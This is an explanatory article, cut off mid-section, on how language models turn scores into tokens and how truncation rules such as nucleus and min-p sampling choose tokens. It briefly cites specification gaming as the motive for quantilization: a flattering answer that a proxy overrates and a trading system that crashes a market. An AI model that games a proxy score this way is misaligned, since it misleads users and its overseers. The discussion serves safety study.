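# Truncated sampling and quantilization for controlling language model outputs

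## How does a language model produce text, and what can a sampling rule restrict?

A language model computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is, and a separate procedure, called the sampling rule or decoding method, picks one. Chatbots and coding assistants write by repeating these two steps, adding a small piece of text each time. Because the model supplies only probabilities, the sampling rule determines which texts can appear and how often. Truncated sampling and quantilization are two ways to restrict the output. Truncated sampling removes continuations to which the model assigns low probability. Quantilization, an idea from AI safety research, takes options from a source that people have reason to trust and picks at random among those that score best on some goal.

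### From scores to probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. Its vocabulary usually contains between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026). One special token marks the end of the text, and generation stops when the model produces it.

At each step the network takes in the text so far and outputs one number for every token in the vocabulary. These raw scores, or logits, can be any real numbers, positive or negative. A function with the name softmax turns them into probabilities: it takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. If z(v) is the score of token v, then

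P(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary.

Softmax uses exponentials to turn the model's scores into the next-token distribution, a list of probabilities that add up to one. Only differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. A token that scores one point higher than another is about 2.72 times as likely. Because an exponential is never zero, every token in the vocabulary has some chance of coming next, even if it would be absurd in context.

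*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, whose scores are 3, 2 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 20.09, 7.39 and 1, which sum to 28.47. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 0.705 for a, 0.259 for b and 0.035 for c.

The probability of a whole text follows from these single steps. It is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with all the earlier tokens in place:

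P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ given x₁) × … × P(xₙ given x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

If three successive tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the three-token text has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. The product shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. A text of a hundred tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about one in 38,000, so programs usually add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves.

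During its main training, a model learns to give high probability to the text in a very large collection of documents, so the probability it gives a passage reflects how typical the passage is of such text. Aboulalaâ stresses that typical does not mean correct, because no term in the training objective refers to the world outside the text. A popular misconception can be more probable than the truth. After this main training, developers usually train the model further on examples and human ratings, which shifts the probabilities towards answers that people prefer, but the network still outputs a distribution over tokens.

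### Picking a token

Aboulalaâ describes decoding as two stages. The program may first alter the next-token distribution, and it then draws one token from the result. To draw a token, the program in effect divides a line of length one into stretches, each as long as one token's probability, and picks a random point on the line. With the scores above, a point below 0.705 gives a, one between 0.705 and 0.965 gives b, and anything higher gives c. Graphics processors often use an equivalent method, the Gumbel-max trick, which adds a particular kind of random noise to each score and takes the token with the highest total. The program can forbid a token under this method by setting its score to minus infinity before adding the noise.

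Plain sampling skips the first stage and draws from the model's distribution as it stands. The program appends the drawn token, runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats. This produces each complete text with exactly the probability given by the product formula, although each draw uses only the probabilities for the next token. Plain sampling seldom produces the most probable text. If the most probable token has probability 0.45 at every step, a figure Aboulalaâ uses for illustration, sampling picks it ten times in a row only about once in 2,900 attempts.

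Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token instead of sampling one. It can miss the most probable text, because that text may not begin with the most probable token. Suppose a sentence can open with "The" (probability 0.6) or "In" (0.4), and the most probable next token has probability 0.5 after "The" and 0.9 after "In". Greedy decoding picks "The" and produces a two-token text with probability 0.30, while the most probable two-token text starting with "In" has probability 0.36.

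Beam search is a partial remedy. It keeps a fixed number of unfinished texts, called the beam width, extends each by every possible token, and keeps only the best results for the next round. A beam of width two would keep both "The" and "In" and find the 0.36 text. It can still miss the most probable text overall, because it never returns to an opening it has dropped. The usual score is the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities. The logarithm of a probability below one is negative, so each further token lowers the sum, which favours short texts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard correction, which is to divide the sum by the text's length raised to a power between 0.6 and 1. For example, five tokens of probability 0.5 have a total log-probability of −3.47 and ten have −6.93, but with the power set to 1, both texts score −0.69. Beam search suits translation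 and summarisation, where the input largely fixes the output's length and content. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, that it suits stories and conversation much less well.

Temperature is the commonest way to alter the distribution before the draw. The program divides every raw score by a number T and then applies softmax. Below 1, T sharpens the distribution in favour of the leading tokens; above 1, it flattens it. For the three-token example the probabilities are:

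| Token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 0.879 | 0.705 | 0.547 |
| b | 2 | 0.119 | 0.259 | 0.331 |
| c | 0 | 0.002 | 0.035 | 0.122 |

Token a is 7.4 times as likely as b at temperature 0.5 and only 1.6 times as likely at temperature 2. The probability of c, the least likely token, changes by the largest factor and is 56 times as high at the higher temperature as at the lower. As T approaches zero, the rule becomes greedy decoding, and as T grows without limit, all tokens become equally likely. At any temperature in between, every token keeps some probability, so temperature can make a token rare but cannot rule it out.

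Ji and colleagues fit these rules into a single scheme that makes clear what there is to adjust. On their account a decoder first chooses a distribution q over the tokens, and q is the distribution that maximises

(expected score under q) − λ × (penalty on q),

subject to any limits on which tokens may have a probability above zero. With λ at zero the penalty vanishes, all the probability goes to the top-scoring token, and the result is greedy decoding. If the penalty is negative entropy (entropy measures how spread out a distribution is), the best q is exactly softmax at temperature λ. For the three tokens and λ = 1, that distribution has an expected score of 2.64 and an entropy of 0.71, a total of 3.35; always choosing a would earn only 3. Temperature therefore sets the price of concentrating on a few tokens. A truncation rule works on the limits instead. It sets some tokens' probabilities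 to zero at each step and rescales the rest so that they sum to one.

Users do not always have access to these controls. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit the settings for temperature and the two best-known truncation rules when using the company's current public model. Some values of those settings return an error.

### Comparing a rule with the model

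Researchers use a handful of terms to describe how far a sampling rule departs from the model it draws on. In an invented example, used below to illustrate them all, an assistant can reply to a question about someone's business plan with a plain answer, a detailed answer or a flattering one.

| Answer | Base probability | Proxy score | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.6 | 5 | 5 |
| Detailed | 0.3 | 7 | 8 |
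| Flattering | 0.1 | 9 | 1 |

The *base distribution* is the distribution of answers or actions that selection starts from. In this example, its probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. For a language model, it is often the distribution that plain sampling produces over whole answers. It can also come from human behavior. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) takes it from recordings of humans performing a task. The safety arguments for quantilization require a trustworthy base distribution, and using a distribution as the starting point does not make it trustworthy.

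The *support* of a distribution is the set of outcomes with nonzero probability. The base distribution's support contains all three answers, and a rule that never returns the flattering one reduces it to the other two.

A *proxy score* is the measurable score that selection uses in place of what people want. For language models, it is typically the output of a reward model, a second network trained to predict how people would rate an answer. The flattering answer in the table has a proxy score of 9 and a true worth of 1, so the proxy overrates it by 8 points. In Carey's simulated driving task, a car has to reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy measures only how far to the right the car is. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a study of selection by flawed scores, compares a proxy that overrates rare, poor answers, such as the flattering one, with a proxy that overrates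 an answer the model already gives often.

The *probability ratio* of an outcome is how many times more likely it is under the selecting rule than under the base distribution. If the base distribution gives the plain, detailed and flattering answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a rule returns them with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the ratios are 0.5, 1 and 4. The largest ratio limits how much more often any bad outcome can occur than under the base distribution. The essay *when to use quantilization* treats it as the quantity to cap.

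The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) condenses the ratios into one number. It is the average logarithm of the probability ratio, with the average taken over the outcomes of the selecting rule:

KL(rule, base) = Σ rule(x) × ln( rule(x) / base(x) ).

For the rule just described, the divergence is 0.3 × ln 0.5 + 0.3 × ln 1 + 0.4 × ln 4, or about 0.35. A rule that always returned the flattering answer would have a divergence of ln 10, about 2.3. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Because the divergence is an average, it can be small even when one outcome has a large ratio. Here, 0.35 corresponds to a ratio of about 1.4, but the rule makes the flattering answer four times as likely.

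The divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. A rule that drops the flattering answer and returns the other two with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 has a divergence of about 0.11 from the base distribution. In the opposite order, the divergence is infinite because the base distribution gives nonzero probability to an answer that the rule never returns.

### Two ways to cut

Sampling rules that remove options fall into two families. One discards the options with the lowest probability under the model, usually afresh at every token. Nucleus sampling, for example, keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a chosen total probability. The other family scores how good each answer or action is and discards the low scorers, usually among whole answers. An example is the quantilizer, which draws at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted base distribution.

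Dropping the least probable of the three answers removes the flattering one and leaves the plain answer with probability 0.67 and the detailed answer with 0.33. Dropping the lowest-scoring answer instead removes the plain one, which was the model's most frequent reply, and leaves the detailed answer with 0.75 and the flattering answer with 0.25. Cutting by probability therefore makes the output more typical of the model, while cutting by score shifts it towards whatever the proxy rewards, including mistakes.

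*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) proposed nucleus sampling because plain sampling produced incoherent text, which the paper attributed to the tens of thousands of individually unlikely tokens at the bottom of the distribution. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilization because an agent that maximises an incomplete goal can find solutions nobody intended. MIRI's *New paper* gives the example of a stock-trading system that makes money without regard for whether it crashes the market.

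Whether a rule works on tokens or whole answers is separate from whether it uses the model's probability or a judgement of quality. Beam search ranks whole stretches of text by the model's probability. Wang and colleagues describe DExpert, which steers each token by a judgement of quality. It raises the probability of tokens that are likely under one model, the "expert", and unlikely under a second, the "anti-expert", for instance to keep out toxic language.

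Whether a rule applies to single tokens or whole answers still matters in practice. A token-by-token rule adds almost no computation, but it can use only the text generated so far. A rule that ranks finished answers can take account of everything in them, but the model has to generate extra candidates that the rule then discards.

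## How do nucleus sampling and related rules choose which tokens to keep?

At each step, a truncation rule has to choose an allowed set of tokens before it can zero the rest and rescale. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, write the result as

P_trunc(x) = P(x) / Z if token x is in the allowed set, and 0 otherwise,

where Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens before rescaling. Z is the *retained mass*. Every kept token becomes 1/Z times as likely as it was, so the proportions among kept tokens stay the same. The rules differ only in how they pick the allowed set.

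Two invented distributions show how they pick it. In the first, a model with a vocabulary of only seven tokens continues the words "For breakfast she ate":

| toast | eggs | cereal | fruit | yogurt | soup | chalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The second distribution is much more peaked. Hewitt and colleagues report that GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, gives the word "is" a probability of 0.96 after "My name". For illustration, we assume six other tokens share the remaining 0.04, with probabilities of 0.02, 0.01, 0.005, 0.003, 0.0015 and 0.0005.

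### A fixed number of tokens or a fixed share of probability

Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Angela Fan, Mike Lewis and Yann Dauphin introduced it in 2018 for generating stories, and k = 40 was common a year later. With k = 3, the breakfast example keeps toast, eggs and cereal. Their probabilities add up to 0.82, and rescaling raises them to 0.61, 0.24 and 0.15.

Holtzman and colleagues objected that no single k suits every context. Hundreds of nouns could reasonably follow some phrases, and a small k excludes most of them, which makes the text bland. After "My name", even a k of 3 includes two tokens that together have only 3% of the probability. A large k would include many unsuitable tokens in such a context, and rescaling would raise each one's probability above what the model assigned.

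Their answer, nucleus or top-p sampling, fixes the probability to keep and lets the number of tokens vary. The allowed set V(p) is the smallest set of most likely tokens for which

Σ P(x) ≥ p, where the sum runs over the tokens x in V(p).

A program sorts the tokens from most to least probable and adds up their probabilities until the total reaches p. With p = 0.85, the running totals in the breakfast example are 0.50, 0.70, 0.82 and 0.90, so the rule keeps four tokens. After "My name", it keeps only the first token. The retained mass is always at least p, so a single step can make a token at most 1/p times as likely as before. Top-k has no such limit because its retained mass depends on how flat the distribution is.

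*Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) describes top-k as finding the set of a given number of tokens with the highest total probability, and nucleus sampling as finding the smallest set that reaches a given total probability.

Nucleus sampling has drawn criticism for keeping too many tokens when the distribution is flat. *Tail Free Sampling*, a 2019 blog post, gives an extreme example from GPT-2. The sorted probabilities levelled off after the first 16 tokens, which held 0.21 of the total probability. A nucleus with p = 0.69 kept 637 tokens, and the extra 621 made up 70% of the probability in the nucleus. The post proposes cutting the list where the sorted probabilities level off. To find that point, the method calculates the drop from each token to the next, then the change between successive drops. It converts the sizes of these changes into shares of their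 total and cuts once the running total of shares passes a threshold, usually between 0.90 and 0.99.

Hewitt and colleagues raised the opposite complaint about peaked distributions. For a document that begins with "Donald", GPT-2 gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 keeps only that token. Nucleus sampling can remove a token with a probability of almost 1 − p just because the probabilities of more likely tokens already add up to p. With p = 0.95, that is almost 0.05, about 2,500 times the average probability of a token in a vocabulary of 50,000.

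### Probability thresholds: epsilon, eta and min-p

Hewitt and colleagues first considered a plain cutoff, epsilon sampling, which keeps every token with P(x) > ε. With a small cutoff of ε = 0.0009, the rule keeps six of the seven tokens after "My name" and drops only the one with a probability of 0.0005. It keeps all seven breakfast words, since even "chalk" has a probability of 0.02. In a real vocabulary, even a cutoff this low removes tens of thousands of tokens.

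A fixed cutoff fails when many tokens are reasonable. After the word "The", nucleus sampling with GPT-2 keeps more than ten thousand words, and the cutoff ε would have to be impractically small to keep as many. If 5,000 tokens were equally likely, each would have a probability of 0.0002, and a cutoff of 0.0009 would reject them all. Implementations therefore need a rule for when no token passes the cutoff. In that case, Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026) use the most likely token in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*.

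Eta sampling, the rule Hewitt and colleagues settled on, lowers the cutoff as the distribution spreads out. It keeps tokens with P(x) > η, where

η = min( ε, α × exp(−h) ).

Here h is the entropy of the next-token distribution, and exp(−h) is the probability each token would have in a perfectly even distribution with that entropy. The rule therefore removes a token only if its probability is low both in absolute terms and relative to exp(−h). "Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing" derives both conditions from a model of how training smooths a language model's probabilities. It sets α to the square root of ε, which leaves one number to tune. With ε = 0.0009, α is 0.03, and the second term sets the cutoff once the distribution is more spread out than an even choice among about 33 tokens. For 5,000 equally likely tokens, the cutoff falls to 0.03/5,000, or 0.000006, and the rule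 keeps them all. Both example distributions are concentrated enough that ε remains the cutoff, so eta sampling keeps the same tokens as epsilon sampling.

Min-p sampling ties the cutoff to the most likely token. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, keep every token for which

P(x) ≥ b × P_max,

where P_max is the highest probability in the distribution and b is a fraction they recommend setting between 0.05 and 0.1. With b = 0.05, the breakfast cutoff is 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025, and the rule keeps six tokens, all except chalk. After "My name" the cutoff rises to 0.048 and only "is" survives. Min-p therefore also drops the less likely continuations that Hewitt and colleagues wanted to save from nucleus sampling. An earlier method, contrastive decoding, had used such a cutoff as one component, and Nguyen and colleagues turned it into a sampling rule of its own.

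Min-p was a response to the behavior of nucleus sampling at high temperature. In one example from the min-p paper, the model has to supply the next word in a sentence that attributes a rainbow to the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. The probability of "light" is 98.3% at temperature 1 but only 34.4% at temperature 3, where nucleus sampling needs at least 18 tokens to reach 90% of the total probability. At that temperature, min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight", with rescaled probabilities of 80.9% and 19.1%.

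### Keeping tokens of typical surprise

Unlike the rules so far, which always keep the most likely token, locally typical sampling can drop it. Meister and colleagues start from the *information content* of a token, −ln P(x), which measures how surprising the token is. The entropy h is the average information content expected at that step. Research on human language suggests that speakers avoid words with far more or far less information than expected, since very surprising words risk misunderstanding and very predictable ones convey little. When Meister and colleagues used language models to measure human-written text on three tasks, the information content of individual words clustered around the entropy.

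The rule sorts tokens by their distance from the entropy,

| −ln P(x) − h |,

and takes them in that order until their total probability reaches a chosen mass τ. The breakfast distribution has an entropy of 1.46:

| Token | Probability | Information content | Distance from entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| toast | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| eggs | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.15 |
| cereal | 0.12 | 2.12 | 0.66 |
| fruit | 0.08 | 2.53 | 1.07 |

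The three remaining tokens are even further away. With τ = 0.3, the rule keeps eggs and then cereal, for a total of 0.32, and stops before toast. Rescaling gives eggs 0.625 and cereal 0.375. A larger τ includes toast again, and at τ = 0.85 typical sampling keeps the same four tokens as the nucleus. After "My name", the entropy is only 0.22, "is" lies closest to it, and the rule keeps only "is".

Meister and colleagues also define the rule as an optimisation problem, in which the allowed set has the smallest total distance of any set whose probability is at least τ. The two definitions can give different sets. In the breakfast example, toast alone reaches τ with a distance of 0.77, whereas eggs and cereal together have a distance of 0.81, so the strict minimum would keep only toast. The standard implementation uses the sorted list.

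Hewitt and colleagues criticise typical sampling because it can remove the most probable words and, like nucleus sampling, can discard fairly likely tokens once the tokens already kept reach the required total probability.

### Cutting on raw scores

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Top-nσ*, moved the cut from probabilities to the model's raw scores. They plotted the scores that a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters gave its vocabulary while answering a mathematics question. Most tokens formed a bell-shaped mass of low scores, and a few leading tokens stood far above it, with the highest about ten standard deviations above the mean. Their rule measures downwards from the top score M and keeps every token with

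z(x) ≥ M − n × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of all the scores in the vocabulary and n is usually 1. They considered treating the leaders as outliers above the mass, using a standard cutoff such as three standard deviations above the mean. But when the top score stood further from the mean, the model was more confident and fewer tokens deserved to stay, so a cutoff measured from the mean would have moved the wrong way.

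The logarithms of the breakfast probabilities can serve as raw scores, since softmax turns them back into the same probabilities. They run from −0.69 for toast to −3.91 for chalk, with a standard deviation of 1.03. The cutoff is one standard deviation below toast's score, at −1.72, so only toast and eggs are kept. After "My name", the leading token is so far ahead that it is the only one kept.

Tang and colleagues proved that temperature does not affect this allowed set. Dividing every score by T also divides the top score and the standard deviation by T, so the inequality holds for the same tokens. They also class min-p as a score-based rule. A token has at least a fraction b of the top probability exactly when its score is within ln(1/b) of the top score, so min-p at 0.05 keeps every token within 3.0 points of the top score. That width is the same in every context, whereas the width for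 top-nσ varies with the spread of the scores.

The standard deviation depends on the score of every token in the vocabulary, including thousands that have nothing to do with the context. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Min-k Sampling*, identify this as the weakness of top-nσ, and it also appears in the breakfast example. If the score of chalk, which the rule already excludes, fell from −3.91 to −10, the standard deviation would rise to 2.84, the cutoff would drop to −3.54, and the rule would keep six tokens instead of two. Lowering one score this way would have a much smaller effect among a hundred thousand tokens than among these seven, but it would still lower the cutoff.

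Min-k replaces the standard deviation with a search for the steepest drop near the top of the list. After sorting the scores as z₁ ≥ z₂ ≥ …, it computes for each rank i

wᵢ = (zᵢ − zᵢ₊₁) / (R × i),

where R is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, and it keeps the tokens down to the rank with the largest w. Dividing by i favours drops near the top. Dividing by R does not change which drop wins, because R is the same at every rank. For scores of 10, 9.8, 9.6, 4 and 3, the drops divided by rank are 0.2, 0.1, 1.87 and 0.25, so the rule keeps three tokens. In the breakfast example the largest value comes right after toast, and toast alone survives.

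Min-k also has a safeguard for very flat distributions, where the search may find no clear drop and stop at the first token. The rule keeps at least τ/R tokens, rounded down, with τ normally set to 3 (not the same as the mass τ in typical sampling). Ding and colleagues prove that temperature does not affect the position of the steepest drop, but their proof does not cover the safeguard, because dividing the scores by T changes R. In the breakfast example, R is 3.22 and the safeguard has no effect. If a program applied temperature 3 first, R would shrink to 1.07 and the rule would keep two tokens. The published procedure avoids this by making the cut before applying temperature.

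### Rules that use the whole distribution

Tan, Wu and Howard (2025), in *p-less Sampling*, wanted a rule with nothing to tune. They keep every token whose probability is at least

L = Σ P(v)², where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

L is the probability that two independent draws from the distribution give the same token. Tan and colleagues interpret one draw as the sampled token and the other as the correct one, using the model's distribution as the best available estimate of what is correct. Under this interpretation, L is the chance that a random draw is right. The rule always keeps the most likely token, because L is an average of the probabilities and cannot exceed the largest. For the breakfast distribution, L is 0.315 and the rule keeps only toast. When the distribution is flatter, L is lower and the rule keeps more tokens.

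Other rules respond to entropy more directly. Mirostat, which Basu and colleagues published in 2021, moves its cutoff during generation to hold the average surprise per token near a target that the user sets. Dia (2026), in *Adaptive Nucleus Truncation for Long-Form Reasoning*, objects that one fixed n in top-nσ cannot serve both decisive and ambiguous positions, and makes the width depend on entropy:

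n = n₀ + γ × h.

In Dia's experiments, n₀ is 0 and γ takes one of ten values between 5 and 32. With γ = 5, the width would be 7.3 standard deviations for the breakfast distribution and 1.1 after "My name", before the program clips it to a permitted range. The method generates practice answers during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. For each answer, a controller picks one of the ten values or turns truncation off, based on how spread out the distribution has been under each option so far. Dia included that last option because training without it started well but later became unstable.

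Entropy can also be used to set the temperature. Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) describe a method that does this, entropy-based dynamic temperature, in *Control the Temperature*. They point out that every rule based on the model's probabilities faces an ambiguity, because a flat distribution may mean that many continuations are good, or that only one is right but the model also gives substantial probability to wrong ones. In a word problem from their paper, the next token is the price of a pair of cleats. The model's most likely token, 20, leads to the correct final answer, and the alternative, 30, leads to a wrong one. Troshin and colleagues train a small classifier on the model's internal activations to recognise positions like this one, and switch to greedy decoding there.

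The table shows the results of applying the rules to the two example distributions at temperature 1. Each entry gives the number of tokens kept, followed by the retained probability mass.

| Rule | Setting | Breakfast | "My name" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | k = 3 | 3 (0.82) | 3 (0.99) |
| Nucleus | p = 0.85 | 4 (0.90) | 1 (0.96) |
| Epsilon, eta | ε = 0.0009 | 7 (1.00) | 6 (0.9995) |
| Locally typical | τ = 0.3 | 2 (0.32) | 1 (0.96) |
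| Min-p | b = 0.05 | 6 (0.98) | 1 (0.96) |
| Top-nσ | n = 1 | 2 (0.70) | 1 (0.96) |
| Min-k | τ = 3 | 1 (0.50) | 1 (0.96) |
| p-less | none | 1 (0.50) | 1 (0.96) |

### Temperature before or after the cut

A program can apply temperature before or after truncating. If it truncates first, the rule uses the model's original distribution, and temperature changes only the probabilities of the tokens that were kept. If it applies temperature first, the rule uses the altered distribution and may keep a different set of tokens. The next table shows how many breakfast tokens are kept in that case.

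| Rule | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.85 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Min-p, b = 0.05 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| p-less | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens, so top-k keeps the same ones whether temperature is applied before or after the cut. Top-nσ does too, by the proof above. In nucleus sampling, applying temperature 2 first lowers toast to 0.30 and raises the unlikely words, so it takes a fifth token to reach 0.85. If the cut comes first, the rule keeps the original four tokens, and temperature 2 then gives them probabilities of 0.40, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.16. At temperature 0.5, applying temperature first leaves only two tokens. When temperature comes first, min-p at 0.05 keeps every token within 3.0 × T points of the top raw score, so doubling the temperature doubles that range.

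The tokens that p-less sampling keeps also depend on whether temperature is applied first. Tan and colleagues compute L after applying temperature and intend the cutoff to change with the temperature. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, classifies both p-less and Min-k as rules whose choice of tokens does not depend on temperature, but the last row of the table is a counterexample.

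Programs differ in whether they apply temperature before or after truncation. Nguyen and colleagues say that two widely used packages, Hugging Face's Transformers and vLLM, compute the min-p cutoff after applying temperature. La Rosa reports that llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers, truncates first by default. The same temperature and p can therefore produce different distributions in different programs. La Rosa tested both orders for nucleus sampling and min-p on seven openly available models and found that the order changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0.

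The order in which a program applies truncation rules also matters. If it applies top-k with k = 3 to the breakfast distribution and rescales, toast and eggs have a combined probability of 0.854, so nucleus sampling with p = 0.85 then keeps only those two. Alone, top-k would have kept three tokens and nucleus sampling four. Nguyen and colleagues advise against such combinations because researchers have tuned each rule's setting for use on its own.

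### Truncation as an optimisation problem

Ji and colleagues' scheme, which chooses the distribution q that maximizes expected score minus λ times a penalty, also covers truncation. Top-k and nucleus sampling both use negative entropy as the penalty and differ only in which tokens they allow. Top-k requires q(x) = 0 outside the k highest-scoring tokens, and nucleus sampling requires it outside V(p). In both cases, the best q is a softmax at temperature λ over the allowed tokens.

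This version of nucleus sampling truncates first, since V(p) comes from the model's original distribution. With λ = 1, it reduces to the ordinary zeroing and rescaling. Maximising the objective is then the same as minimising the KL divergence from q to the model's distribution, so the rescaled distribution has the smallest divergence of any that avoids the forbidden tokens. That divergence is −ln Z, or about 0.11 for the breakfast nucleus, which retains 0.90 of the probability.

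The scheme explains the rescaling but takes the set of allowed tokens as given. The optimisation could use any other rule's set as its constraint, and it provides no basis for choosing between them.

A different penalty can make the cut by itself. At the best q, the quantity

z(x) − λ × (slope of the penalty at q(x))

has the same value, c, for every token with a nonzero probability, and is no greater than c for the others. The slope of negative entropy, 1 + ln q(x), falls without limit as q(x) approaches zero. The quantity would then exceed any c, so without explicit limits no token can end up at zero. Replacing the entropy penalty with half the sum of the squared probabilities removes this obstacle, because the slope is then simply q(x), and the solution becomes

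q(x) = max(0, z(x) − c) / λ,

with c chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. This is sparsemax, an existing alternative to softmax that gives low-scoring tokens a probability of exactly zero. For three tokens a, b and c with scores 3, 2 and 0, setting λ = 2 puts the cutoff at 1.5 and gives them probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. With λ = 6 the cutoff falls to −0.33, and the third token returns with a probability of 0.06.

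## Why does removing unlikely tokens help, and what has been proved?

The usual explanation for why truncation helps starts with how language models are trained. For each token of training text, the model incurs a loss of −ln P(x), where P(x) is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 2.3 for a probability of 0.1 and 13.8 for a probability of one in a million. It grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a single observed token with probability zero would make the total loss infinite. A model can avoid this by moving a little probability from the likely tokens to the rest of the vocabulary. If it moves 1%, the loss on each likely token rises by only about 0.01.

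Hewitt and colleagues add that large models are mostly trained on each document only once. Each new batch can contain surprises, so training keeps rewarding the model for spreading some probability everywhere. This does no harm in scoring existing text, since even poor sentences need a ranking, but sampling from the same distribution sometimes produces tokens that nobody would write.

### The smoothing model

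Hewitt and colleagues express this idea as a mixture. They write the model's next-token distribution as

P(x) = λ × P*(x) + (1 − λ) × Q(x).

P* is the true distribution, from which the human-written training text came, and Q is a nearly uniform smoothing distribution. The weight λ on P* never falls below a floor close to 1, with 0.8 as the suggested value. Q gives every token a probability between (1 − u)/V and (1 + u)/V, where V is the vocabulary size and u is a constant. The aim of truncation is then to keep tokens in the support of P* and drop those whose probability comes only from Q.

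A token outside the true support has a P*(x) of zero, so its probability under the model is (1 − λ) × Q(x). With λ at 0.8, u at 0.5 and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is at most 0.2 × 1.5/50,000, or 0.000006. Any token with a higher probability must be in the true support, so a truncation rule should not remove it. Hewitt and colleagues call this the absolute probability principle.

Hewitt and colleagues' relative probability principle also assumes that the smoothing weight shrinks as the true distribution spreads out. They set the weight so that a token outside the support has a probability of at most α × exp(−h), where h is the entropy of P*. When all tokens are unlikely, a rule should therefore remove only those that are unlikely even compared with the rest. They argue that a model based on counts can give k tokens a probability of 1/k each only after seeing at least k examples, so a spread-out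 distribution reflects plenty of evidence. They consider this probably their weakest assumption. Troshin and colleagues pointed out that a flat distribution can also mean that the model gives substantial probability to wrong continuations.

If the smoothing model is right, a cutoff at the smaller of the two limits removes every token outside the true support, while a lower cutoff could keep one. Eta sampling uses a similar cutoff, but replaces the true entropy with the model's own entropy and the first limit with a tuned constant ε. The usual ε of 0.0009 is 150 times the limit of 0.000006 in the example, so the rule can also remove many tokens in the true support.

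Nucleus sampling breaks the absolute probability principle, because at p = 0.95 it can discard a token whose probability is about 8,000 times the limit in the example. Hewitt and colleagues suspected that this makes repetition hard to escape, because a repeated phrase can push the probability of its next token above 95%, and nucleus sampling then discards every other token. They took the openings of 101 Wikipedia biographies, repeated the last three tokens five more times, and had GPT-2 continue. With the second-largest version, 47% of the completions under nucleus sampling kept repeating, compared with 26% under eta sampling.

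### Is the tail mostly noise?

Human-written text offers a check on the smoothing model. If much of the probability in the tail came from Q, writers would choose tail tokens less often than the model's probabilities imply. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, ran five open models over fiction, encyclopedia articles and news. They counted how often the token a writer had chosen fell outside the allowed set:

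| Rule | Probability removed | Writers' tokens removed |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18% | 18.8% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 8% | 8.1% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 4% | 4.7% |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.0009 | 6% | 6.7% |

The two columns nearly match. Under the mixture formula, the first should exceed the second by roughly the smoothing weight, so that weight appears to be small. Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that matching totals do not show that the probabilities of individual tokens are right. Even a tiny smoothing weight could matter in a long text. If Q supplied one token in a thousand, a thousand-token text would have a 63% chance of containing at least one token from Q.

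In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) measured how language models can misjudge the probability of individual texts. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million web sentences and treated its output as an artificial language, whose probabilities they could compute exactly. They then trained new models on a million sequences from that language. The new models gave genuine sequences too little probability, especially rare ones, and tended to give corrupted sequences too much. More training data reduced the shortfall but did not eliminate it. A threshold cannot correct these errors, because it treats a rare but sensible continuation the same as a malformed one with equal probability.

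### How one bad token spoils what follows

Hewitt and colleagues demonstrated the damage with a 5-gram model, an older kind of language model that predicts each token from the previous four. It counts which tokens followed those four in its training data, which here consisted of 10,000 documents. Without smoothing, every five-token stretch it generates has occurred in the data, so the text is coherent over short distances. They then mixed in the uniform distribution. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, for example, the formula is

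P(x) = 0.99 × P_count(x) + 0.01/V.

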